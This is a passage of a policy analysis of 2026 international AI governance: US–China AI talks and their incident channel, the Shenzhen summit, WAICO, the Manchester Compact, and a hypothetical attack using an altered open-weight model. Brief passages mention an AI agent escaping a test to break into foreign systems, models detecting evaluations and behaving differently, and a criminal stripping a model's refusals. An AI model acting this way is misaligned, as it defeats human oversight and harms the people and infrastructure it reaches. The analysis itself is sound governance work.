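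That agenda covers most of what both China and the safety-led governments care about. A Kenyan official could raise access to computing power in the same meeting where a British official described a new test for dangerous abilities. The Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary of the discussion, which governments do not have to adopt, and the Dialogue does not negotiate rules. After the 2027 session, the co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, as part of a wider review of the Global Digital Compact.

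A government can therefore attend without promising anything, and such a meeting will probably affect governments' conduct slowly, if at all. It might help officials find partners or copy a rule that works elsewhere. One test will be whether the 2027 consultations produce a text with specific measures, such as a shared format for reporting incidents. WAICO has pledged to support the UN's work, and its members could propose such a text together.

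Kratsios told a UN meeting in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The Dialogue has no such control at present, so this objection makes more sense as a prediction that a UN forum will acquire powers over time. The mandate for "common understandings" gives that prediction some support. Still, a treaty would bind only the governments that consented to it, so the United States could take part in the Dialogue and refuse to join anything that came out of it.

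### Earlier talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides announced no joint measures.

Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was only a political statement, with no inspections and no definition of control, and neither government had said it planned to let a machine make such a decision. But both governments included nearly the same commitment in their public accounts of the meeting, so each could later hold the other to it.

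Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but the formal arrangements came only at his next meeting with Xi.

Chinese and US officials laid the groundwork for that meeting during trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams had discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led on the subject for the United States, and his direct access to Trump and established relationship with Chinese negotiators probably helped. But because these discussions are tied to trade, a dispute over tariffs could interrupt talks about safety, and finance officials will need a lot of help from people who test models.

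### The September agreement

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American account of the results, and the Chinese government published its own on 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which each announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

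The two governments do not agree on what to call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout and calls the talks the China–US AI Dialogue. The name has no practical importance, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about announced agreements, because one government announced this one within hours of the meeting and the other's text did not reflect it.

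CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups, which could help keep disputes from escalating. The two governments had also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries.

Both sides defended the dialogue at home. China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Kratsios was more guarded, writing that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The talks involve only two governments, and either can leave. The Trump administration evidently sees such talks with its main rival as compatible with its rejection of international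 rules.

### How the incident channel might work

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some commentators compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. An AI channel could similarly help if one country mistook an accident for an attack.

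If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese electricity company, Chinese investigators who traced the intrusion to servers in the United States would have to decide whether the American government had ordered it. A quick warning from Washington, with technical details they could check, might persuade them that it had not. The same would apply if a Chinese agent broke into an American hospital. Bessent gave this kind of reason in November when he said that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

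The receiving government would also have to believe the message, since a country that had attacked deliberately could use the channel to claim it was an accident. Detailed evidence, such as the agent's instructions and a record of what it did, would make a warning more convincing, but it might also reveal how an unreleased model works or which security holes it found. The sender might have only an hour or two to decide whether preventing a misunderstanding is worth giving a rival useful information.

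The governments have not publicly answered some basic questions. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan points out, although the United States had earlier proposed a system for incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

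A narrow definition of an incident would leave out many of the cases that have happened. If the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal had broken into a Chinese health agency instead, American officials might have decided that the breach did not threaten anyone's national security, while Chinese officials might have seen a foreign power inside a government computer. The channel would be most valuable in such cases, so a threshold based on how much suspicion an incident is likely to cause would work better than one based only on damage.

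Speed is another problem, because a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. A hotline between the two governments would not have shortened OpenAI's delays in recording and reporting the Australian breach. California requires large developers to report critical incidents to the state, but the September agreement does not require American companies to tell the federal government. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, but that rule covers harm to networks in China. For the channel to work quickly, each government probably needs a domestic rule requiring its developers to report when a model gets into a foreign system.

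Experience with other US–China hotlines is discouraging. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart over an existing line, and China declined. Neither government is publicly known to have sent a warning through the AI channel, so it has not yet been tested in a comparable way.

### Whether the dialogue has met

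In their September texts, both governments promised a "next" exchange in November. The word "next" suggests that they regarded their September talks as the first. Whether the November exchange took place depends on what counts as an exchange. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted it as the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

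On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Such an exchange would require people who know how to run these tests. Trump and Xi did discuss AI on 19 November, so the governments can reasonably say the AI talks took place on schedule. But neither the Chinese account of the meeting nor Bessent's interview afterwards describes a separate session of specialists or an exchange of testing methods.

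If testers from the two sides meet, they could start with biological risk, which both already study. They could compare test questions without showing each other any unreleased system. An agreed test for this one danger would be a modest result, but outsiders could check it, unlike the dialogue's other promises.

### What the leaders agreed on safety in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November for the third time in 2026. Trump told the APEC leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety. These positions are compatible because two governments can coordinate without global regulation, though some headlines presented them as opposites.

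It is harder to reconcile the accounts of what they agreed.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Trump said he and Xi had agreed to work out joint measures | Xi said the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" on safety risks |
| Human control | Bessent expected talks on keeping human judgement in command | Xi said AI must always remain under human control |
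| Military decisions | Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans must be involved | No mention |

The Chinese column comes from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government published on the day of the meeting. It records what Xi proposed on AI but no reply from Trump on the subject. It uses the word "agreed" for a plan to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, so it does report agreements, but it does not describe AI safety as one.

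Trump's claim appears in *Trump Reports an Agreement with Xi Jinping on AI Safety Measures* (2026), a report by Russia's state news agency, RIA Novosti. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news aggregator BigGo Finance, goes further, reporting that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". It does not explain what the guardrails would be. It also reports that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed its definition.

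Together, the two governments' statements show only that they intend to keep talking about AI safety. There is no published list of guardrails, and no sign that either country must change a law or delay a model. Trump had said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He may have changed his mind in two months, or meant something vague enough to fit both statements.

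The United States still seemed to put competition first that week. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting. The day after it, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

### Human involvement in military decisions

Bessent made the claim about military AI in the same interview. He counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But during the interview he described the agreement in several ways that differ in meaning.

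The widest version of the rule is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes. Bessent also said that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. If a general orders an attack using drones that choose their own targets, the order satisfies the narrower rule about starting major operations but breaks the wider one, because no human is involved in deciding whom the drones kill. Armed forces that want to use autonomous weapons could easily accept the narrower rule.

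The word "involved" is just as vague. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve a list of 50 targets is involved, but has less than half a second for each. A serious rule would have to specify how much time and information the person needs, and whether the system stops if nobody responds. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

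Bessent's account may still be accurate despite China's silence. Governments leave things out of their accounts of meetings for many reasons, and Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control is consistent with what Bessent reported. But Xi was speaking about AI in general, and China has not publicly confirmed that his demand covers weapons. The Shenzhen understanding is therefore weaker than the Lima one, which covered only nuclear weapons but which both governments announced.

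The earlier behaviour of the United States and China also gives some reason for doubt. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a conference in Spain endorsed principles on military AI, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, but the United States and China both declined. They may find it easier to make such a promise privately to each other than in a public document with dozens of signatories, but a private promise is also easier to reinterpret.

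A clearer commitment remains most likely on nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. The talks could extend the Lima statement to Russia. Verification would be very difficult, since no government will let a rival inspect the software that controls its nuclear forces. But all three countries have an interest in keeping a faulty program from starting a war.

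Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they issued a joint text there that mentioned military AI, it would show whether China accepts Bessent's account.

### Two shared scientific reports

Researchers from both sides have worked together more steadily than their governments have. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also helped write the EU's Code of Practice, and the British government provides its secretariat. An interim version came out in May 2024, a full edition in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026.

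More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the safety report. About 30 countries, including China, nominated advisers, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. The United States has the most frontier developers, and its government backed the first edition. It declined to back the second, which China's government supported, although American researchers still took part.

The report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well the safeguards work. It does not recommend policies, and governments that nominate advisers take on no obligations. The 2026 edition warned that some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which makes safety evaluations less reliable. It also said that several companies had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a beginner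 make biological weapons. Annual reports go out of date quickly in this field, and this one came out before the summer's series of intrusions by AI agents.

The report's influence on the EU's Code is hard to prove. All four risks that the Code requires companies to examine appear in the report, and Bengio worked on both documents, so some of the report's reasoning probably reached the Code through him. But companies and safety institutes were already studying the same risks, and European officials might have chosen them anyway.

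Bengio is also a member of the UN's scientific panel, so the panel and the Safety Report could easily share work. The panel answers to nearly every government and covers AI's benefits and social effects as well as its dangers, while the Safety Report has had longer to develop its methods and concentrates on the most capable models. If both continue, developing countries may pay more attention to the panel because they had a vote on its members, even where the Safety Report is more detailed.

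The World Internet Conference's 2025 report, led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has a similar mix of people. The conference, a Chinese organisation, was the host, and a researcher from a British university shared the leadership, roughly the reverse of the arrangement for the Safety Report. The conference's report is also non-binding. Its support for a framework centred on the UN matches Chinese government policy, so it would be hard to argue that the report changed Beijing's position.

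Zeng also sat alongside people from American technology companies on the UN advisory group whose proposals led to the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly created both bodies within a year of the group's final report. Among all these contacts, this is the clearest case of joint work by specialists leading governments to act, though the result was another forum for discussion.

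### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The G20 is a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, the EU and the African Union. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction.

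The proposed compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Nobody has signed it, and it does not yet bind any government. The G20 could bring both camps into one negotiation with far fewer participants than the UN. Five of its members (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa) have signed the WAICO agreement, and its members also include most of the governments with well-known safety institutes.

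Human oversight should be the easiest part to agree on, at least in general terms. Xi asked for it in Shenzhen, and Bessent has said much the same. Disclosure could build on the US–China incident channel if it were extended to other countries, which would have helped Australia. Independent checks will be harder, because China would have to consider whether to let outsiders examine its companies' models, and the White House has so far preferred auditors hired by the companies themselves.

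The G20 works by consensus, so any member can block a text. Stan reports that the United States has already asked the group not to govern AI. Britain could try to meet that objection by making the compact voluntary, but then it would resemble the summit declarations governments have signed since 2023. To meet the standard of practical clarity that Britain applied to the Paris statement, the Manchester text would need to specify which incidents countries must disclose, how quickly and to whom.

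Britain's own law is another weakness. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. Waiting could keep British rules compatible with what other countries accept. It also means Britain will be asking other governments to support independent checks while its own AI Security Institute still has to ask developers for permission.

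## Whether the two systems can work side by side

WAICO and the safety-led frameworks could coexist, because they mostly do different jobs and their rules do not yet contradict each other. Safety institutes could test models while WAICO spreads access to them. The two sides could also accept some of each other's test results, or agree on limits for the most serious risks and compete over everything else. Each arrangement depends on conditions that governments have not yet met. The clearest gap would appear after an attack that used an altered open-weight model, because no one is required to send the model to qualified testers or warn other countries about it.

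### Why the two sides built different institutions

*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) argues that governments shape an international institution to fit the problem they want it to solve. The two kinds of problem that matter most here are enforcement problems, where a government can gain by breaking an agreement that benefits everyone, and distribution problems, where governments all want an agreement but disagree about who should get what.

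Safety rules create an enforcement problem, because a government that lets its own developers skip a test gains time on its rivals. Koremenos and colleagues expect small memberships in such cases. If one of three members cheats, the other two may have to suspend cooperation to punish it. Access to AI is more of a distribution problem, for which they expect wide membership because more members make more trades possible. A country that gets few training places might accept cheap computing power instead. The small network of safety institutes and the open membership of WAICO both fit this pattern.

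The theory also explains why a WAICO signature is weak evidence that a government intends to cooperate. A demanding entry requirement, such as the World Trade Organization's (WTO's) insistence that applicants change their economic laws, screens out governments that don't intend to, but WAICO has no comparable requirement.

WAICO's voting rule fits Koremenos and colleagues' predictions less well. They expect the largest contributors to get the most control, as they do at the World Bank, but China has one vote like every other member. China may have accepted less control because it thinks equal votes attract members. It can also keep its larger programmes outside the organisation, where the Council cannot vote on them. Xi's 5,000 training places, for example, are a Chinese government pledge, so China can decide who gets them.

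### Overlapping rules and rival bodies

Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, studied what happens when several institutions govern the same subject. Their case was the ownership of seeds and plant genes, which five separate sets of international rules covered. They put forward four expectations:

- existing rules limit what negotiators can write into new ones
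- governments take an issue to whichever forum suits them best, a practice known as forum shopping
- contradictions appear where two sets of rules meet
- governments often agree on vague wording and settle the details later, when they apply the rules

AI rules could conflict in Serbia, which is both a WAICO signatory and an EU candidate. If WAICO's Council recommended that members admit open-weight models without further tests, Serbia could do so today but might have to stop on joining the EU. Negotiators often avoid such conflicts with a savings clause, which keeps a new rule from changing members' other obligations. The Council could attach one to every standard it adopts.

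*Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) describes how governments that cannot change an existing institution may deliberately found an overlapping, competing one. A case counts as contested multilateralism only if an established institution already has rules for the subject, a dissatisfied coalition moves its efforts elsewhere, and the challenger's rules conflict with the established ones or significantly change them.

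Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO this way. The second condition clearly holds, because China has complained about exclusive groups since 2023. The first holds only loosely, because no single body was in charge of AI. The third is doubtful. WAICO admits states without a values condition, which is a real change in practice, but it has not adopted any rule that contradicts the OECD's principles or the AI Act. It already competes for members and influence, and could become a rival source of rules when it starts issuing standards.

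Rival institutions sometimes learn to cooperate. Germany, Denmark and Spain thought the International Energy Agency was too attached to fossil fuels, so they led the creation of a separate agency for renewable energy. Seventy-five states signed up in January 2009, despite American resistance. Four years later the new agency had well over 100 signatories, including the United States and all but two of the older agency's other members. Morse and Keohane report that the older agency also seemed to become more positive about renewables.

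The World Health Organization fared less well after it closed an international vaccine programme in 1999. Donors and health groups set up the vaccine alliance GAVI outside the WHO, which became a partner in GAVI but lost much of its authority over vaccine coordination.

These cases are only partly encouraging. Germany belonged to both energy agencies and did not regard other members of the older one as military rivals. China, by contrast, is outside the network of safety institutes, and Washington treats Chinese models as a security threat. Countries with ties to both sides, such as Kenya and Brazil, would have to do more to connect them.

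Governments can also strengthen their bargaining position by founding a rival institution. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that competition initially reduces the gains from cooperation, but that dissatisfied governments show their determination by accepting this loss. Established institutions may then accommodate them. WAICO is a weak signal so far because its members have given up very little for it. A large Chinese contribution would be a stronger signal, but safety institutes would also need something to offer in return, such as a place for Chinese testers in joint exercises.

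### One central body or many

A single organisation for AI would avoid many of these conflicts. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) weighed that option in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, using the history of trade and environmental agreements.

Separate bodies can undermine each other for years. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to correct the mistake. A central body might have noticed the conflict sooner. It would also be cheaper for poor countries, which struggle to send specialists to many meetings.

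However, large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. AI moves much faster than trade. In May 2019, 91 months before December 2026, ChatGPT was still three and a half years from release. A central body can also fail all at once, or survive in a weak form that blocks better ideas.

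Forum shopping can help or hurt. Campaigners and governments that could not get strict limits on landmines in one forum negotiated a separate treaty in 1997. But powerful countries usually have more forums to choose from. Morse and Keohane describe how rich countries, frustrated with the UN's intellectual property agency, moved the subject into trade negotiations. Developing countries accepted stricter patent rules there for fear of losing the benefits of trade.

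For AI, the deciding argument is probably the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. The United States rejects a global authority and China is unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors, so a body that both joined would probably be weak. A stricter body would lack at least one of these two countries, which have the most important developers. Cihon and colleagues expected fragmentation to continue and proposed monitoring whether the bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether they fill gaps in governance. Open conflict between WAICO and the safety-led frameworks is still rare. Coordination has hardly begun, since WAICO cannot act until its agreement takes effect.

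### What WAICO might become

Before WAICO's agreement was signed, Guey and colleagues considered three roles for it: competing with Western-led bodies, complementing the UN, or helping developing countries form a common position and take it to larger forums. They thought the last role, as "a caucus with an address", fitted WAICO best.

The signed agreement supports that reading but does not settle the matter. WAICO's functions include building consensus among members and promoting convergence with the UN process. These would let it complement the UN, unless its members used their common position to weaken the UN's work on human rights. WAICO could also act as a caucus only if its members agreed with each other, and Brazil and Belarus, for example, may both want cheaper computing power but vote differently on surveillance.

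Michael Caster thinks WAICO could do harm without replacing any existing institution. In the CEIAS collection, he argues that an organisation also shapes international practice by training officials, setting technical standards and building networks. He expects WAICO to make state control of information seem normal in these ways. He sees the same preference for state control in China's UN diplomacy, which favours government-led processes over those that give companies and civil society a formal role.

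The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Basu, who also believes that China wants to spread authoritarian norms, notes that a decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy has not fully won over developing countries. India and Indonesia have adopted internet controls mainly for domestic reasons. To test Caster's claim, researchers could compare WAICO members' laws and UN votes before and after they joined, and check whether those of similar non-members changed in the same way.

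Veronika Blablová doubts that WAICO is mainly about setting norms. Based on the evidence available in August, Blablová saw it mostly as a way to group projects China already ran with individual countries. But Blablová thinks WAICO could encourage stricter testing, and those projects could still spread safer practice if members used them to ask for it.

Basu argues that developing countries should not have to choose between China's diplomacy and the Trump administration's unpredictable commercial approach. Basu also wrote in May that these countries had not backed Beijing's proposed institutions, but that was out of date two months later, when WAICO had 29 signatories. The argument about choice has held up better, since several signatories also work closely with Washington or Brussels. Countries could still have to choose if the United States made chip licences conditional on leaving WAICO,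 or if WAICO's standards made Western products hard to use.

*Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), published on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog a week after the signing, proposes a more ambitious plan. It would give WAICO power to set binding safety standards, monitor compliance, collect incident reports and run a facility for evaluating frontier models. Governments would begin with a general treaty and add stricter protocols as they reached agreement. A fund for technology transfer would give poorer members a reason to take part.

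The signed agreement contains none of these safety powers, and American companies would be unlikely to hand unreleased models to a body in Shanghai. A smaller step looks practical: WAICO's members could promise to notify it when they depart from its safety recommendations. Countries that depart from international aviation standards must already notify the organisation that sets them. Notification would show who ignored WAICO's recommendations without forcing anyone to change a law.

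### Testing in one system, access in the other

A division of labour would let each side keep doing what it already does. Safety institutes would test models, and WAICO would help members find, adapt and pay for them. A Zambian hospital choosing a model through WAICO's matching platform could then see how that model performed in a British or Singaporean test.

For the two systems to work side by side, the AI safety institutes would have to test the models that WAICO's members use, including cheap ones much less capable than frontier models, and test them in those members' languages. They would also have to publish results that buyers without specialist staff could understand. WAICO would need to show those results on its platform even when they embarrassed a Chinese supplier. Its Council could require every product listing to state the exact version tested, who tested it and when.

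The arrangement would break down if either side used its role against the other. Chinese suppliers would distrust tests that Washington timed to help American exporters, and safety institutes would lose interest if WAICO listed products that had failed serious tests. The arrangement would also be fragile if WAICO's members had no say in what the institutes tested, because they would be relying on foreign experts for safety just as they now rely on foreign companies for technology.

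Separating the two jobs completely also has a drawback. Koremenos and colleagues point out that linking issues can make a bargain possible. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, for example, offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. If WAICO supplies AI without safety conditions, it gives up a similar bargaining tool, and the safety institutes have little of their own to offer. WAICO could create a modest link by giving extra computing power or funding to members that report incidents and train testers.

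### Accepting each other's tests

Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's test result instead of repeating the test. This could save money for companies and for governments with few testers. But two authorities can agree on a testing method and still not trust each other's results.

Agreeing on a method is easier. Koremenos and colleagues treat technical standards as having almost no enforcement problem, because countries gain by using the same standard and have little reason to abandon it. Countries may still argue over whose standard to adopt. Governments face more temptation with test results, since they can help a national champion by being lenient.

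Recognition can also make forum shopping dangerous. If five laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and a developer needs only one pass, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41 per cent

This estimate assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. Laboratories that use similar tests tend to make similar mistakes, which would lower the figure, but one careless laboratory could raise it well above 41 per cent. Developers should therefore have to register every test in advance and disclose failures as well as passes.

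The two systems could recognize each other's safety certificates for a narrow danger, such as help with biological weapons, if both sides used the same test method, inspected each other's laboratories and could suspend recognition after a bad result. Each certificate would have to identify the exact model file. It could do this with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered even one parameter. A user could then check that a downloaded model was the tested one, though not that it was safe in every setting.

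A broader agreement would probably break down over political content, and over closed models if either side kept its tests secret.

### A minimum agreement on the gravest risks

The two sides could also leave most disagreements unresolved and agree on a short list of dangers. Their governments might, for example, require developers to withhold models that give beginners substantial help with biological weapons, while still competing over chips, standards and customers. The United States and China would have to take part, but most other countries would not need to join at the start.

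A simple model from game theory shows when such an agreement can last. Suppose each government gains 3 points a year while both keep to the limit. A government that cheats gets 5 points in the first year, but the other discovers it and cooperation ends, leaving each with 1 point a year. Let *d* be the value a government places on a point next year compared with a point today. It does better by keeping its promise if

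3 ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

which is true when *d* is at least 0.5. If cheating pays 9 points instead of 5, *d* must be at least 0.75. Slow detection has a similar effect. If a government can collect 5 points for two years before the other notices, the original minimum rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

The invented numbers help explain which risks are suitable for an agreement. Neither government gains much from a public model that helps amateurs grow a virus, so neither has much reason to cheat. Cyberattacks are harder because both governments want strong hacking tools for their own agencies. A limit on releasing models with strong hacking abilities to the public might last, but a ban on building them probably would not.

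Detection may be the weakest part of the plan. A developer can use a dangerous model internally for months without outsiders knowing. Koremenos and colleagues expect governments to give a central body more work when they cannot observe each other's behaviour, and collecting information is the least intrusive form of that work. The plan could follow the OECD's anti-bribery convention, under which each country enforces the rules against its own companies and a central inspection system checks that it does. Washington and Beijing might accept reports from national authorities before they accepted foreign inspectors.

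The agreement would be most likely to break if one side believed it was about to gain a decisive lead, because future cooperation would then look less valuable. A dispute over tariffs or Taiwan could also end it if the governments linked the issues. It would fail if a developer in a third country published an equally dangerous model, so the two governments would eventually need to bring in every country with a frontier developer.

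### An attack with an altered model

A hypothetical attack shows how these arrangements would work in practice. In this example, WAICO is operating and Zambia is a member. A criminal downloads a Chinese open-weight model, disables its refusals of harmful requests, trains it further on hacking material and runs it on a rented server in another country. The model breaks into Zambia's main payment system and shuts it down for three days.

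Zambian police and cybersecurity officials can investigate the damage at home, but they need help from the other country's police to seize the server. WAICO cannot order that help or send investigators, since neither power is among the functions Magliveras lists.

The reporting rules have gaps. Zambian law determines whom the payment company must tell. The Chinese developer might have to report to the EU's AI Office if it sells the model in Europe, the model meets the EU's test for systemic risk, and the duty covers harm from an altered copy outside Europe. That last condition is uncertain. The developer may also never learn of the attack, and even if it did report, the information would go to Brussels. The US–China incident channel does not include Zambia, and WAICO's listed functions create no duty to report.

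| Step | Who could do it | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate in Zambia | Police and cybersecurity officials | Zambian authorities |
| Seize the server | Police in the country where it is | Depends on that country's law and treaties |
| Report to an AI regulator | The developer | The developer, if a rule covers the case |
| Test the original model | Any capable laboratory | Nobody, unless its government orders it |
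| Send the altered copy to testers and warn other countries | Police, WAICO or a safety institute | Nobody |

Laboratories in London and Shanghai could both test the original model fairly easily because its weights are public, and they could try to reproduce the criminal's changes. But they would need the altered copy to learn how far the criminal had improved the model and whether existing defences could stop it. If police seized the server, they might keep the copy as evidence and never show it to an AI specialist.

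National cyber-emergency teams exchange warnings about attacks, so other countries might learn which internet addresses to block. They might not learn that the attacker had used an altered AI model, what the model could do or how to recognise it. South Korea, whose banks suffered a comparable attack in 2026, at least has its own safety institute. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the international network of safety institutes, so its officials would know whom to call, but no foreign institute would have to help.

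WAICO's Council could set up a small incident desk to fill much of this gap without changing the treaty. The desk could receive evidence from a member, send it to one Chinese laboratory and one foreign safety institute, and share their findings with every country in both systems. Neither would have to recognise the other's results, because each would run its own test. Members would need to agree in advance on how to protect evidence and what to publish, since a full description of the altered model could help other attackers.
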